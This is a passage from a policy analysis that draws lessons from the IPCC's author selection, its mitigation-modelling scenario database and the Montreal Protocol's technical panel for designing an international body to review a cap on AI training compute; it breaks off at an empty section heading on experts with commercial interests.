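Some people within the IPCC want firmer rules. At an expert meeting in Geneva in September 2025, 114 participants discussed gender, diversity and inclusion. The draft recommendations, which the IPCC circulated in March 2026, invite the Bureau to consider minimum numbers for under-represented regions and groups, and to examine whether citizenship or residence is the better criterion for diversity. The draft leans towards residence, on the grounds that authors who live in poorer countries bring local perspectives and help their governments feel that the reports are partly theirs.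 Participants did not agree on everything, and the Panel has not adopted any of the recommendations as rules.

Lack of money can keep some authors from taking part, even when the author list is geographically balanced. Authors work unpaid for the equivalent of several months, and those from developing countries often rely on the IPCC's Trust Fund for travel. In a letter about the seventh assessment, the IPCC warned governments that it might have to limit how many people it supports and could not guarantee that the support would continue. The Geneva draft also raises the possibility that some of the fund's money goes to institutions in rich countries because of how the fund treats citizenship and residence. A compute body that paid its members would avoid most of this problem, and with a few dozen members the cost would be modest.

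### Who is heard after selection

Being selected as an IPCC author does not guarantee influence over the report. In *Climate for women in climate science*, Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018) surveyed more than 100 women who had written for the IPCC. Many said they were treated well and could shape the report, but others said that some women were poorly represented or had little say. Race, nationality, discipline and command of English could each make this worse. According to Pacific Standard's *Fixing Sexism at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a third of respondents said childcare and family duties had kept them from participating fully. The survey included no men, so it cannot be used to compare women's experiences with men's.

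The IPCC created a Task Group on Gender in 2018, which sent a survey to 1,520 contributors and received 533 replies. Women were more likely to reply than men (39% against 28%), and people with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply.

| Response | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that discussions represented all points of view | 64% | 78% |
| Had seen someone ignore a woman | 52% | 30% |
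| Had seen someone else take credit for a woman's idea | 38% | 24% |
| Named childcare as a barrier to their own work | 44% | 24% |
| Named a lack of confidence in challenging others as a barrier | 40% | 26% |

Most men and women were still positive about the experience. More than three-quarters thought that the gender balance had improved, and 89% valued what they had learned. But roughly one in three women had at some point heard it suggested that they were chosen because they were women. The IPCC had an aim of gender balance but no numerical target. Its experience suggests that even an aim can cast doubt on the people it brings in, as critics often warn that quotas do.

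An interviewee told Standring and Lidskog that men from the global south who don't speak English as a first language also go unheard. Some of the loudest participants had told the same interviewee that they felt they had to push things through because the subject was urgent and the deadline was short. A compute body would work under much shorter deadlines. If its members had a week to settle on an efficiency rate, the fluent and confident ones would probably decide it, whatever the composition of the panel. Collecting written estimates from every member before any discussion would be an easy safeguard.

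### Whether balance wins acceptance

The IPCC is an intergovernmental body because a rich country, the United States, wanted it to be one. According to Green European Journal's *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics*, scientists in 1988 thought the evidence already justified a climate convention. The United States, then the largest emitter, wanted agreement on the facts first. It accepted a new scientific panel but insisted that governments control it.

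Few scientists from developing countries wrote for the IPCC's first assessment, and many of these countries' governments saw it as a product of the industrialised countries. The IPCC had set up a special committee on developing countries' participation in 1989, before it finished the report, but this did not resolve their concerns. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly gave the climate treaty negotiations to a new committee under its own authority instead of leaving them with the IPCC, where developing countries felt outnumbered.

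The IPCC later reserved a co-chair's post in each working group for a developing country and added geographical representation to its rule for selecting authors. In 2015 the Panel also agreed to encourage co-chairs to bring more developing-country experts into author teams and technical support units (IPCC, 2018). Over the same period, governments from every region continued to approve its assessments by consensus.

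This sequence is consistent with the claim that balance wins acceptance, but doesn't prove it. Developing countries' own research grew in those years, and the IPCC paid for some of their experts to travel. Above all, every government could contest the summary for policymakers line by line before approving it, and a state that can change a sentence it dislikes has less reason to care who drafted it. Distrust also outlasted the reforms. In the 2000s, participants from the global south were still complaining that the IPCC presented a northern view of climate change.

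People who have worked in the IPCC mostly believe that balance matters. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees thought that six well-chosen white European men could write a very good report, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact that an IPCC report does". In Anthropology News, an anthropologist who has written for the IPCC attributes much of the reports' success to the support that diverse authorship secures from member countries.

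These are the views of authors and organisers, who have reason to think well of their own arrangements. Supporting the claim would require testimony from ministers or delegates who accepted or rejected a finding because of who had written it. *Science for transformative change (2024)* doesn't include such testimony either. It draws on interviews with 18 IPCC experts, only three of them from the global south. One describes governments' ability to agree on the summaries as "somewhere on the spectrum from remarkable to miraculous", but credits the combination of scientific and government input and doesn't mention the nationality of authors.

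Record representation has not ended the arguments. When the European Union and Japan pushed for a faster timetable for the seventh assessment, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya resisted. According to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*, they argued that haste would harm scientific rigour and limit participation from developing countries. Some of them may have had other reasons to want a later report. On 16 October 2026, the IPCC's chair suspended a plenary session in Addis Ababa because governments still could not agree on the timetable, or on the 2027 budget, according to the American Geophysical Union's page *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*. Participation gives governments a reason to accept the outcome, but they can also use it to argue for delay. A compute body would have to expect that argument from any state that preferred the existing cap.

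### Complaints about quality

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures after errors were found in the fourth assessment. Some of the scientists it consulted complained that the IPCC had chosen authors for their region rather than their competence. The council recommended formal criteria for choosing authors but did not call for an end to regional balance. It also advised the IPCC to look for local experts for regional chapters, but to include experts from outside the region who could make an essential contribution. Section 4.3.2 now contains almost the same advice.

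Standring and Lidskog's interviewees made similar complaints but blamed nominations. One said that in some countries an official in a science agency picks senior men who often know nothing about climate change, "and that means we don't get the best people". A balance rule makes this worse when a Bureau must choose among a country's weak nominees, but the cause is the country's closed nomination process. Another interviewee had sought better nominations in Africa by telling researchers about the opportunity and helping the Bureau notice important people with low publication scores. A third argued that authors who start with modest records gain from the contacts they make, which is partly a case for using the seats as training.

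Neither the council's correspondents nor these interviewees show that weaker authors made a report less accurate. The IPCC is well protected against that because each chapter has many authors and outside reviewers comment on the drafts. *Science for transformative change* reports some 200,000 review comments on drafts of the sixth assessment. Overall balance also leaves room for concentrated expertise. CIPS's *Whose Views?* found that 20 to 30 mostly European researchers formed a close-working core in the mitigation group. A small compute body would have far fewer people to rely on. If five members of a panel of twelve could not check an efficiency estimate, the other seven would have to do all the checking, and a conflict of interest or an illness among them would immediately weaken it.

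### The United States leaves

In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped an American delegation from attending the IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China. *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that the administration also ended its financial support for the IPCC and declined to nominate authors for the seventh assessment. The United States had given about $1.8 million in 2024, nearly five times as much as Germany, the next largest donor.

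Observer organisations can nominate too, and several American universities already had that status. In March 2025 ten institutions, including Princeton, Yale and Rutgers, founded the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, which the American Geophysical Union hosts. A month later the alliance submitted 282 nominations (the union's page also gives 284). The IPCC appointed 63 American scientists. If all of them came from the alliance's list, the IPCC chose 22% of the alliance's nominees, compared with 18% of all nominees. The alliance has since raised money for the appointed scientists' travel, which the State Department used to fund.

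On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC, along with dozens of other international bodies and agreements. The IPCC replied the next day that participation was voluntary and remained open to every UN member, "with or without a formal announcement". According to the alliance, more than 70 US citizens and US-based experts kept their roles as authors, review editors and committee members. Katherine Calvin, whom the administration had dismissed from her post as NASA's chief scientist, still co-chairs the working group on mitigation.

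Published counts of American authors differ. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* gives 46, down from 210 in the fifth assessment. Tandon counts 55 by workplace, and Harvey and Schonhardt report 63. The counts probably differ in how they treat dual citizens, foreigners at American universities and Americans abroad. A treaty that set a national maximum would have to specify in advance how to count these people, because on these figures the United States could be under or over a limit of 60.

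Even with the alliance, federal scientists largely stayed away. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the sixth assessment and one in the seventh, whose entry lists a retirement date of April 2025. Pamela McElwee, who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that she was not worried about the lower American total, "because it's made space for other folks". She was more concerned that the government might tell those selected what they could do.

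The episode also bears on the acceptance claim. The United States had more authors in the sixth assessment than any other country, and its government left anyway. It objected to climate policy, and Trump calls climate change a hoax, so a few more American authors would hardly have changed his mind. Representation may reassure a government that is willing to act on the findings, but it is unlikely to sway one that rejects the purpose of the assessment.

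A compute body could protect its access to American specialists in the same way, by letting universities and non-profit organisations nominate alongside governments. Epoch AI, MIT and MIRI could then nominate people even if the US government refused to. Staff at Google DeepMind or OpenAI would be harder to keep, since they would need their employers' permission and the government has more ways to pressure a company than a tenured professor. The IPCC can finish a report without the United States because its reports bind nobody. However many Americans helped calculate a compute cap, a cap without US participation would leave out the country with about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power.

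## Climate mitigation modelling, a concentrated specialty inside the IPCC

The IPCC's mitigation group draws its authors from many countries, but a handful of modelling teams supply its best-known numbers. A compute review body would probably also have a balanced panel judging estimates from a small quantitative field.

### How a scenario reaches the IPCC

A mitigation model, known in the literature as an "integrated assessment model", is a computer model of energy, land and the economy that produces emission pathways. Modellers enter assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of technologies, then set a climate target, often as a budget of carbon dioxide that the world may still emit. Many models then calculate the cheapest way to meet the target. Each run produces one scenario, which might include closing coal plants in the 2030s, expanding wind power and planting forests,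 with separate figures for each region up to 2100. A simpler climate model estimates the warming that would follow, and the IPCC sorts the scenarios by that estimate.

Some of the assumptions are matters of judgement, such as the discount rate, which determines how much less a cost counts when it falls later. A high rate lowers the calculated cost of delay, so modelled emissions tend to fall slowly at first, with more carbon removed from the air late in the century.

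Because such choices matter, modelling teams often run their models on the same question and compare the answers. Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios*. The organisers write a protocol that sets out the topic, the scenarios to run and the variables to report. The teams run their models and send the results to the organisers, who assess and publish them. The data then go to the IPCC's database. Fujimori and colleagues count 1,336 scenarios in the sixth assessment, 937 of which came from such comparison projects.

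Who gets to join a project therefore matters. Until the 2000s most projects ran under the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University, which invited teams it knew and funded some of them. European Union research programmes have since taken over much of the work. A team generally has to belong to the funded consortium to join an EU project, though the consortium can include members from outside Europe. The EU projects that Fujimori and colleagues list had 3 to 11 models each, while several of the Stanford forum's had 18 or 19.

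### Four models, two thirds of the scenarios

Any team could submit published scenarios to the sixth assessment's database, which received scenarios from more than 50 models. The 1,202 scenarios behind the report's main statistics came from only 13 of those models. The table below takes its counts from Sognnaes and Peters, *Supplementary Information to ‘Influence of individual models and studies’*, and adds where each model is based.

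| Model | Home | Scenarios submitted | Scenarios used |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMIND | Germany | 323 | 297 |
| MESSAGE | Austria | 297 | 266 |
| IMAGE | Netherlands | 156 | 142 |
| WITCH | Italy | 176 | 115 |
| POLES | European Commission | 138 | 114 |
| COFFEE | Brazil | 84 | 65 |
| AIM | Japan | 165 | 55 |
| GCAM | United States | 157 | 48 |
| Five others | Various | 166 | 100 |

Most of the models in the scenario database came from European institutions, with the United States second, according to CICERO's *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*. The top four models, all European, supplied 68% of the scenarios used. Only one of the 13 models, COFFEE, is from a developing country. Five of the 14 scenarios submitted from the Chinese model C3IAM passed the quality checks, but none reached the final set.

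The same four models had supplied only 41% of the scenarios submitted, so much of the concentration arose during screening. The IPCC's quality checks raised their share to 49%. The larger increase came at the next step, which required enough emissions data to estimate a scenario's warming. Several of the excluded models cover a single sector, such as buildings or transport, and could not have supplied this data. The requirement was reasonable, but it favoured large, long-established teams. A review body that accepted only efficiency estimates with every training run documented could unintentionally narrow its evidence in the same way.

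### What happens when one model is missing

Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, tested how much this concentration affected the results. Both work at CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo. They took 27 findings from the mitigation report's summary for policymakers, removed one model at a time from the database and recalculated each median. They then did the same with studies, because one comparison project, ENGAGE, had supplied 591 of the 1,202 scenarios.

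The summary reports that scenarios limiting warming to 1.5°C cut greenhouse gas emissions by a median of 43% between 2019 and 2030. Governments included the 43% figure in the Sharm el-Sheikh Implementation Plan, the agreement they reached at the 2022 climate conference. The median is 50% when scenarios from the REMIND model are excluded.

The median of the 97 scenarios in the 1.5°C group is the 49th when they are ranked in order, and 41 of the 97 come from REMIND. REMIND cuts emissions more slowly than most other models before 2030 and faster afterwards, which pulls the median down. Removing MESSAGE's 20 scenarios usually changes the median little because their results are closer to the middle.

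| Median in 1.5°C scenarios | As reported | Without REMIND | Equal weight for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gases by 2030 | 43% | 50% | 45% |
| Cut in coal use by 2050 | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| Cut in gas use by 2050 | 43% | 29% | 33% |

Dropping one model changes the median coal cut about as much as relaxing the target from 1.5°C to 2°C, since the median cut in the 2°C scenarios is also 83%. In 16 of the 27 findings, the reported median was closer to REMIND's median than to the median of all other models combined. Other results were robust, such as the median year in which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero. It stays within a year of 2052 whichever model is removed, because the two largest contributors are both near the middle.

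The 50% figure is not necessarily correct, because REMIND may describe the near future better than other models and leaving it out is an extreme test. Giving each model equal weight moves the 2030 figure by only two points. But equal weighting is also a choice, and it can make a large difference to other results. The median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gases is 2098 if every scenario counts equally, 2085 if every study does, and after 2100 if every model does. Part of this spread comes from the ENGAGE project, which ran one type of scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions could not fall below zero. None of those scenarios reached net-zero greenhouse gases by 2100, so the median year depends partly on how many of them modellers ran.

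Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it to match a known population. Sognnaes and Peters point out that nobody knows the right population of scenarios. It could be everything published or every plausible future, including those no one has modelled. Climate physicists can give more weight to models that reproduce past observations well, but mitigation models have no agreed test of this kind. Beath, Smith and colleagues have since proposed a method for weighting collections of scenarios in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, though any method has to define what a good sample would be.

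Efficiency estimates have an advantage because a forecast of a 20x rise in one year can be compared with the models developers release during that year. A review body could then give more weight to forecasters with good records, but it would first have to agree on how to measure the gain, which specialists already dispute.

### Why balancing the authors leaves this unchanged

If half the people who wrote the sixth assessment's mitigation chapters had been replaced by colleagues from Africa and Asia, the new team would still have had to assess the same database, including its 41 REMIND scenarios. It could have presented the numbers differently, but so could the original team. The chapter on scenarios had already warned that uncorrected statistics from the database might mislead, but the summary used them.

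Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, examined all 33,585 references in the six mitigation reports. They conclude that having more diverse authors does not directly lead to more diverse evidence. Research by mitigation modellers accounted for about 10% of the references on average, several times its share of the mitigation literature. Chapters that relied heavily on this research made up 14% of the reports since the third assessment but received 29% of the citations in the summaries.

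Few people wrote the mitigation modelling research in IPCC reports, and most were men at institutions in Western Europe and the United States. On average, twelve researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the modelling research in each report. The early reports lower that average because the field was tiny then, and by the sixth assessment the number was 23. About four in five of those 23 also helped write the assessment.

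The overlap creates a conflict of interest. Yamina Saheb, a lead author in the mitigation group, told African Arguments' *Modelling injustice* that the scenarios chapter was dominated by people from institutions in the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), the modellers' association. They were judging pathways from their own field. But excluding them would have removed many of the people best able to find mistakes. A compute body drawing on a few dozen specialists would face the same choice. It would be more practical to bar members from reviewing their own estimates than to keep everyone who produces estimates off the panel.

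Even so, the overlap doesn't fully explain the modellers' influence. Between the fifth and sixth assessments, the share of leading modellers who were also IPCC authors rose from 76% to 83%, yet modelling research became less prominent. It made up more than a tenth of the references in over 60% of the fifth assessment's chapters, but in only 20% of the sixth's. Gusheva and colleagues suggest that other fields had grown faster. If so, the growth of research in those fields broadened the evidence more than any change in the author teams did.

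Authors from different countries may also have learned their methods in the same places. Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, traced the careers of the fifth assessment's mitigation authors and found that American and British institutions dominated their training. A small number of authors wrote together regularly. Europeans often published with colleagues from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, while Americans published more among themselves. Corbera and colleagues doubted that wider geographic participation brings as many new viewpoints as its supporters expect.

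Shared training doesn't prove shared opinions, and an Indian economist with an American doctorate may know Indian coal policy far better than any of her former teachers. But counting panel members by citizenship or workplace would not show that five of them had learned to estimate efficiency from the same supervisor. A compute body could ask candidates to declare their training and frequent co-authors alongside their financial interests.

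### The equity critique and the modellers' replies

Researchers from the global south object to the scenarios themselves. Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, analysed 556 scenarios that divide the world into ten regions. In all of them, today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue to 2050. Developed countries in 2050 still burn more fossil fuel per person than developing countries, and remove less carbon dioxide from the air.

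According to African Arguments, Africa cuts its emissions by 80% by 2030 in the scenarios, against 50–55% for North America and Europe. Critics attribute such results largely to models that minimise the world's total cost, which puts more of the effort in places like India and Africa, where a solar plant or a new forest usually costs less than in the United States. Saheb calls the scenarios "neo-colonialist" because they do not bring living standards in the south and north closer together. CarbonCopy adds that coal, which developing countries rely on most, declines fastest in the pathways. This criticism relates to Sognnaes and Peters' result that the 95% median cut in coal use depends heavily on REMIND.

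The modellers' main reply is that a cost-effective pathway shows where cuts are cheapest, not who should pay for them. Pachauri, Pelz and colleagues make this argument in *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments*, where they describe the IPCC's investment pathways as "agnostic" about finance and separately calculate what each region would contribute under principles of fairness. Their co-authors include Keywan Riahi, a leading modeller, and Youba Sokona, a former IPCC vice-chair who has also criticised the models for perpetuating poverty.

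This addresses the complaint about costs better than the complaint about development. If Germany pays for a solar plant in Kenya, the scenario still assumes the same low Kenyan income in 2050. Changing that income figure requires different assumptions at the outset.

Many modellers now accept at least part of the criticism. Gilli, Grottera and colleagues, who ran eight large models to study inequality, concede that mainstream assessments often omit how inequality interacts with climate change. *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* calls for scenarios that share effort unequally between countries and include the flow of finance. It also calls for work with under-represented communities that goes beyond consulting them. Low, Brutschin and colleagues, in *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling*,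 interviewed 39 experts and grouped their suggestions under three headings, ranging from better representation within existing models to links with new ones.

Kanitkar and colleagues write that the lack of diversity among model builders "may not be the critical reason" for the lack of equity, though they think it raises serious questions. A team in Delhi that minimised global cost from the same assumptions would probably have reached similar results, but it might have been quicker to question those assumptions.

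The dispute also suggests that geographic balance alone does not win acceptance. Nearly half of the sixth assessment's authors came from developing or transition countries, yet India raised concerns about the equity of the models in IPCC sessions in 2022, and the African Group of Negotiators was among those that did so at the 2023 climate conference. Some governments also have an economic interest in slower cuts to coal, but their complaint was about who had built the models and the assumptions used, which a balanced list of authors does not address. A government facing a lower compute cap could make the same complaint about efficiency estimates from Epoch AI or MIT, however many countries the review panel represented.

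### An open comparison platform

Fujimori and colleagues propose opening the comparison projects to any team in the world with a suitable model. Their plan borrows from climate physics, where a long-running international project coordinates comparisons of physical climate models under published rules. It would work in four steps:

1. A team sends a short proposal to a central organisation, setting out the question, the scenario design and the minimum that a model must represent. The organisation endorses proposals that are worth many teams' time.
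2. A steering committee publishes the full protocol for comment before anyone runs it. Outsiders can criticise the assumptions, and modellers can ask for changes that would let more of them take part.
3. Any team that wishes to join registers its model, runs the scenarios and submits the results to a shared database. Checks compare the results with historical data, look for implausible short-term changes (such as a sudden wave of new nuclear plants) and test whether the parts add up to the totals.
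4. The steering committee writes up the findings and releases the data, which can then go to the IPCC.

The second step is mostly new. The sixth assessment already accepted scenarios from anyone, but four European models still dominated, partly because outsiders had little say in the projects that generated most of the scenarios. If a Brazilian or Indian team can object to a protocol before the runs begin, it can influence what every other model calculates. The seventh assessment has begun with the easier part. IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites all modelling teams to contribute to an open database, and particularly encourages scenarios about equity. Scenarios had to arrive by 29 September 2026 to be considered for the first draft, and the IPCC's authors still decide which ones to use.

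The most basic difficulty Fujimori and colleagues admit is a lack of funding. Several governments support the organisation behind the physical climate comparisons, but the modellers' consortium has no similar support. They also want funding from a range of countries, so that no single country can bias the results. Staff time is short too, because many more submissions would need checking, and they expect research to become less efficient. They suggest automating the checks and introducing the system gradually.

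The third difficulty is uneven quality. Teams in China and Brazil have long experience and mainly need steady funding, but many other countries have no team and would have to start with basic training. Some models also lack data on certain gases. The organisers could fill these gaps with common estimates, but each gap filled this way makes the models less independent of one another.

The proposal's 14 authors include researchers from the institutions behind MESSAGE and IMAGE, and they name IAMC as a strong candidate to run the platform. They know how the present system works and are offering to give up some control over it. Anyone who shares Saheb's worry about the consortium would want another organisation to approve the proposals.

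### What an equivalent for efficiency would need

No comparison project of this kind appears to exist for algorithmic efficiency, but judging by the climate case, a review body would need shared data, a common protocol and independent reruns.

The shared data would be a list of AI models with their training compute, test scores and the method behind each estimate. At least two teams in different countries should separately estimate the compute of the most important models, so that the list doesn't depend on Epoch AI alone. The list should flag any compute figure that an analyst inferred from test scores, so that efficiency studies can leave it out.

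The protocol would specify in advance the unit of compute, the tests that define capability, the period covered, and how to treat distilled models and post-training. Teams could still add results under their own definitions, but the body would have at least one set of estimates that are easier to compare because they share definitions. Publishing the protocol for comment would give governments without specialists a real part in the work, since a minister's adviser can ask why a test covers only English without knowing how to estimate the compute used in a training run.

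Independent reruns go further than climate comparisons usually do. When modellers run several models on one question, the spread in results shows how much their choices matter, but a programming error in one model can be mistaken for a difference in judgement. In a rerun, a second team takes the first team's data and code, checks that it gets the same answer, and then varies the choices. Statistical studies would need only an ordinary computer to rerun, but studies that train models at several sizes need AI chips, which would limit how many countries could repeat them.

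Sognnaes and Peters' test would be a good first exercise. Applied to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6x a year, it would mean leaving out one LLaMA family at a time. The rounded rates for the three families imply that removing LLaMA 3.1 lowers the combined rate to about 4.4x, while removing the second family raises it to about 8.1x. After two years, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 5.1 × 10²⁴ at the lower rate and 1.5 × 10²⁴ at the higher one. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be lawful under the first cap but would need twice the compute permitted under the second. A panel that saw only the 6x figure would not know that the model's legality depended on a single LLaMA family.

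The timetable would have to be much shorter than in climate research, where a comparison project can take years. A body that reviewed its cap every few months could keep one protocol and rerun it whenever new models appeared. It should also write down its quality checks before the estimates arrive. Otherwise members will already know which submissions would lower the cap when they decide which are too weak to count.

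## The Montreal Protocol's technical panel

The Montreal Protocol, unlike the IPCC, sets limits that bind governments. The 1987 treaty restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it now also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of them but warm the climate. Governments tighten the limits as industry learns to do without the chemicals, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises them on industry's progress. TEAP's work is among the closest international parallels to advising on a lower compute cap.

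### How advice reaches governments

TEAP has 21 members and oversees five technical options committees, which cover foams, fire suppression, the fumigant methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration and air conditioning. According to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), more than 150 experts serve on the panel and its committees, all unpaid. Panel members can spend up to half their working time on panel work.

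TEAP's committees write most of the material. TEAP reviews their reports and can add comments, but it may change only errors of fact and wording, and only if the committee's co-chairs agree. A compute body could use this rule to stop a politically balanced upper panel from bargaining over an efficiency estimate. But that panel would need more members from outside the committees than TEAP has, because 13 of TEAP's 21 members co-chair the committees whose reports they review.

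Article 6 of the treaty obliges governments to reassess the limits at least every four years using evidence from expert panels. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* also describes a yearly cycle in which TEAP normally finishes its progress report in May or June, delegates discuss it in June or July, and governments take decisions at the Meeting of the Parties towards the end of the year. TEAP presents technical and economic information but may not recommend policy. A compute body under the same restriction would estimate how fast efficiency was rising and what each possible cap would allow, and governments would choose the cap.

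Governments can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty through an "adjustment", which binds every party without a new round of ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Developing countries can therefore block an adjustment together, whoever sits on the panel. This makes it hard to tell how much TEAP's balanced membership contributes to governments' acceptance of its advice.

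### An aim of about half

The treaty calls developing countries with low consumption of the controlled chemicals "Article 5 parties", after the article that gives them later deadlines. In 2012 governments adopted TEAP's current terms of reference in *Decision XXIV/8*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The terms set an overall goal that "about 50 per cent" of the members of the panel and its committees come from Article 5 parties. The goal carries no penalty if missed, but it is far higher than the IPCC's recommended minimum of one or two developing-country authors per team.

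The panel's terms set no numerical requirement for gender. Governments must fill the committees' co-chair posts in a way that promotes "a geographical, gender and expertise balance", and must consider gender when choosing the panel's senior experts. The same clause in an earlier version of the terms, also published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, mentioned only geography and expertise.

In May 2026, ten of the 21 panel members (48%) came from Article 5 parties, and six (29%) were women. Having a numerical target for Article 5 members but only vague wording on gender can't fully explain the difference, because the IPCC raised its share of women authors to 46% without a numerical target. The share of women among refrigeration engineers and industrial chemists probably matters too.

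The 50% goal shares a weakness with the IPCC's rule. China is an Article 5 party, so Chinese specialists could fill the whole developing-country half of a compute body that adopted the same goal.

TEAP's membership lists also show what happens when an expert's listed country differs from the employer's. The refrigeration committee has 42 members, 18 of them (43%) listed under Article 5 parties. Five of those 18 work for organisations based in developed countries:

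| Employer | Employer's location | Country listed for the member |
|---|---|---|
| University of Birmingham | United Kingdom | Turkey |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | United States | Peru |
| New Cold System | Italy | Burkina Faso |
| International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis | Austria | India |
| International Institute of Refrigeration | France | Tunisia |

If members were counted by where they work, the committee's Article 5 share would fall to 13 of 42, or 31%. Some of these five may know conditions in their listed countries very well, but a government that wanted experts living under its own regulations might not accept them as equivalent.

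### Telling governments which skills are missing

Governments nominate panel members through their national focal points, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years. Appointments are personal, and *Decision XXXVI/17*, also published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, endorses each co-chair by name and country. Committee members are easier to appoint because the co-chairs do it themselves and can suggest names to a government instead of waiting for it to find someone. The panel can also set up a temporary group for a short task, and its own co-chairs may nominate the members.

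Nobody who currently represents a government under the treaty may serve on the panel, but other government employees may. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP members*, one member discloses that the US Environmental Protection Agency has an interest in the panel's work because the agency enforces the treaty's limits in the United States.

The main difference between this system and the IPCC's is a list of missing skills. TEAP publishes this "matrix of needed expertise" every year, and its nomination form includes a question about whether the government has consulted it. The entries below come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026).

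| Committee | Skill needed | Where from |
|---|---|---|
| Fire suppression | HFCs and their alternatives | Central or South America, the Middle East, southern Africa |
| Fire suppression | Halons (fire-extinguishing gases) in merchant ships, and their recovery from shipbreaking | Pakistan |
| Foams | Preparing polyurethane ingredients | Particularly southern Africa, South Korea, the Middle East and Latin America |
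| Medical and chemicals | Making aerosols and inhalers | Africa, China, South America, developed countries |
| Medical and chemicals | Making semiconductors and other electronics | East Asia, developed countries |
| Refrigeration | None | |

Most of these entries pair a skill with a place, often because the knowledge is local. Somebody who has worked with Pakistan's shipbreakers knows how much halon they recover from old vessels, while a chemist in Germany would have to guess. In such cases, the same candidate can provide both geographic balance and technical depth.

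A compute body could write some entries like this, such as one for an engineer who has trained large models on Huawei's chips or for someone who can test models in Hindi or Portuguese. But the statistics behind an efficiency estimate are the same in every region. The body could therefore justify fewer of its regional seats on technical grounds than the Montreal panel can, and it would have to justify the rest on political grounds.

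A vacancy can stay open after it is published. The 2025 version of *TEAP expertise required* already included HFCs and their alternatives in fire suppression, and the same entry is first on the 2026 list. An empty row can also be misleading. The refrigeration committee lists no needs, but 39 of its 42 members have terms that end in December 2026, so it is relying on most of them to return.

TEAP reports that some committees have lost key people because they retired or their employers withdrew support. The foams committee has lost its experts in producing the gases that make foam expand. Travel money is also a problem, but often for different people than at the IPCC. The treaty's budget can pay for members from Article 5 parties to attend meetings, while members from rich countries depend on their employers or governments, some of which have stopped paying. A member based in Cairo declares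 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC members* that the secretariat covers his travel and that he contributes his own time.

TEAP says it puts expertise first when it recruits, and it treats regional and gender balance as additional goals. All its meetings and reports are in English, which further narrows the choice of candidates. A compute body that worked only in English would exclude some of the Chinese engineers it most needed.

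### The faster phase-out of 2007

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were introduced as a temporary replacement for chlorofluorocarbons. They harm the ozone layer less, but they still damage it and also warm the climate. Under the schedule in force at the start of 2007, developing countries could keep increasing their use of HCFCs until 2015, then had to freeze it and stop altogether by 2040.

In March 2007 nine governments, including the United States, Argentina and Brazil, submitted six proposals for a faster schedule. In August a TEAP task force reported on how much ozone depletion and warming an earlier phase-out would prevent. Governments met in Montreal in September and agreed on an adjustment. Developing countries would freeze their use in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010, then cut it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025. They would end their use in 2030, except for a small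 allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. The adjustment also raised developed countries' cut for 2010 from 65% to 75%.

The order of events suggests that the panel did not start the push for faster cuts. Governments had already made their proposals, and the task force gave them common estimates for comparing the options. It's harder to establish how much those estimates changed anyone's position. In a later decision on nominations, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, governments credit the panel's "independent technical and scientific assessments" with helping them make well-informed decisions. Such praise is common in diplomatic texts, but here it at least comes from the governments that used the advice, and they praise the panel's independence, not its balance.

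Most HCFCs went into air conditioners, refrigerators and insulating foam. The engineers who designed and tested these products, many of whom worked for manufacturers, were the ones to judge whether a substitute would work in them. The phase-out schedule they helped inform is now well advanced. TEAP reports that China allocated no production quota in 2026 for HCFC-141b, which manufacturers used to expand foam.

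The 2007 adjustment could give factories more than twenty years' notice of the final date because a molecule of HCFC does the same damage in 2030 as in 2007. A compute body could not set its steps so far ahead, because efficiency gains let developers do more with the same compute each year. If governments fixed a five-year schedule for a compute cap on the assumption that efficiency would grow 3x a year, and it grew 6x, the largest lawful training run would end up with 2⁵, or 32, times as much effective compute as they had intended.

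### Experts with something to sell

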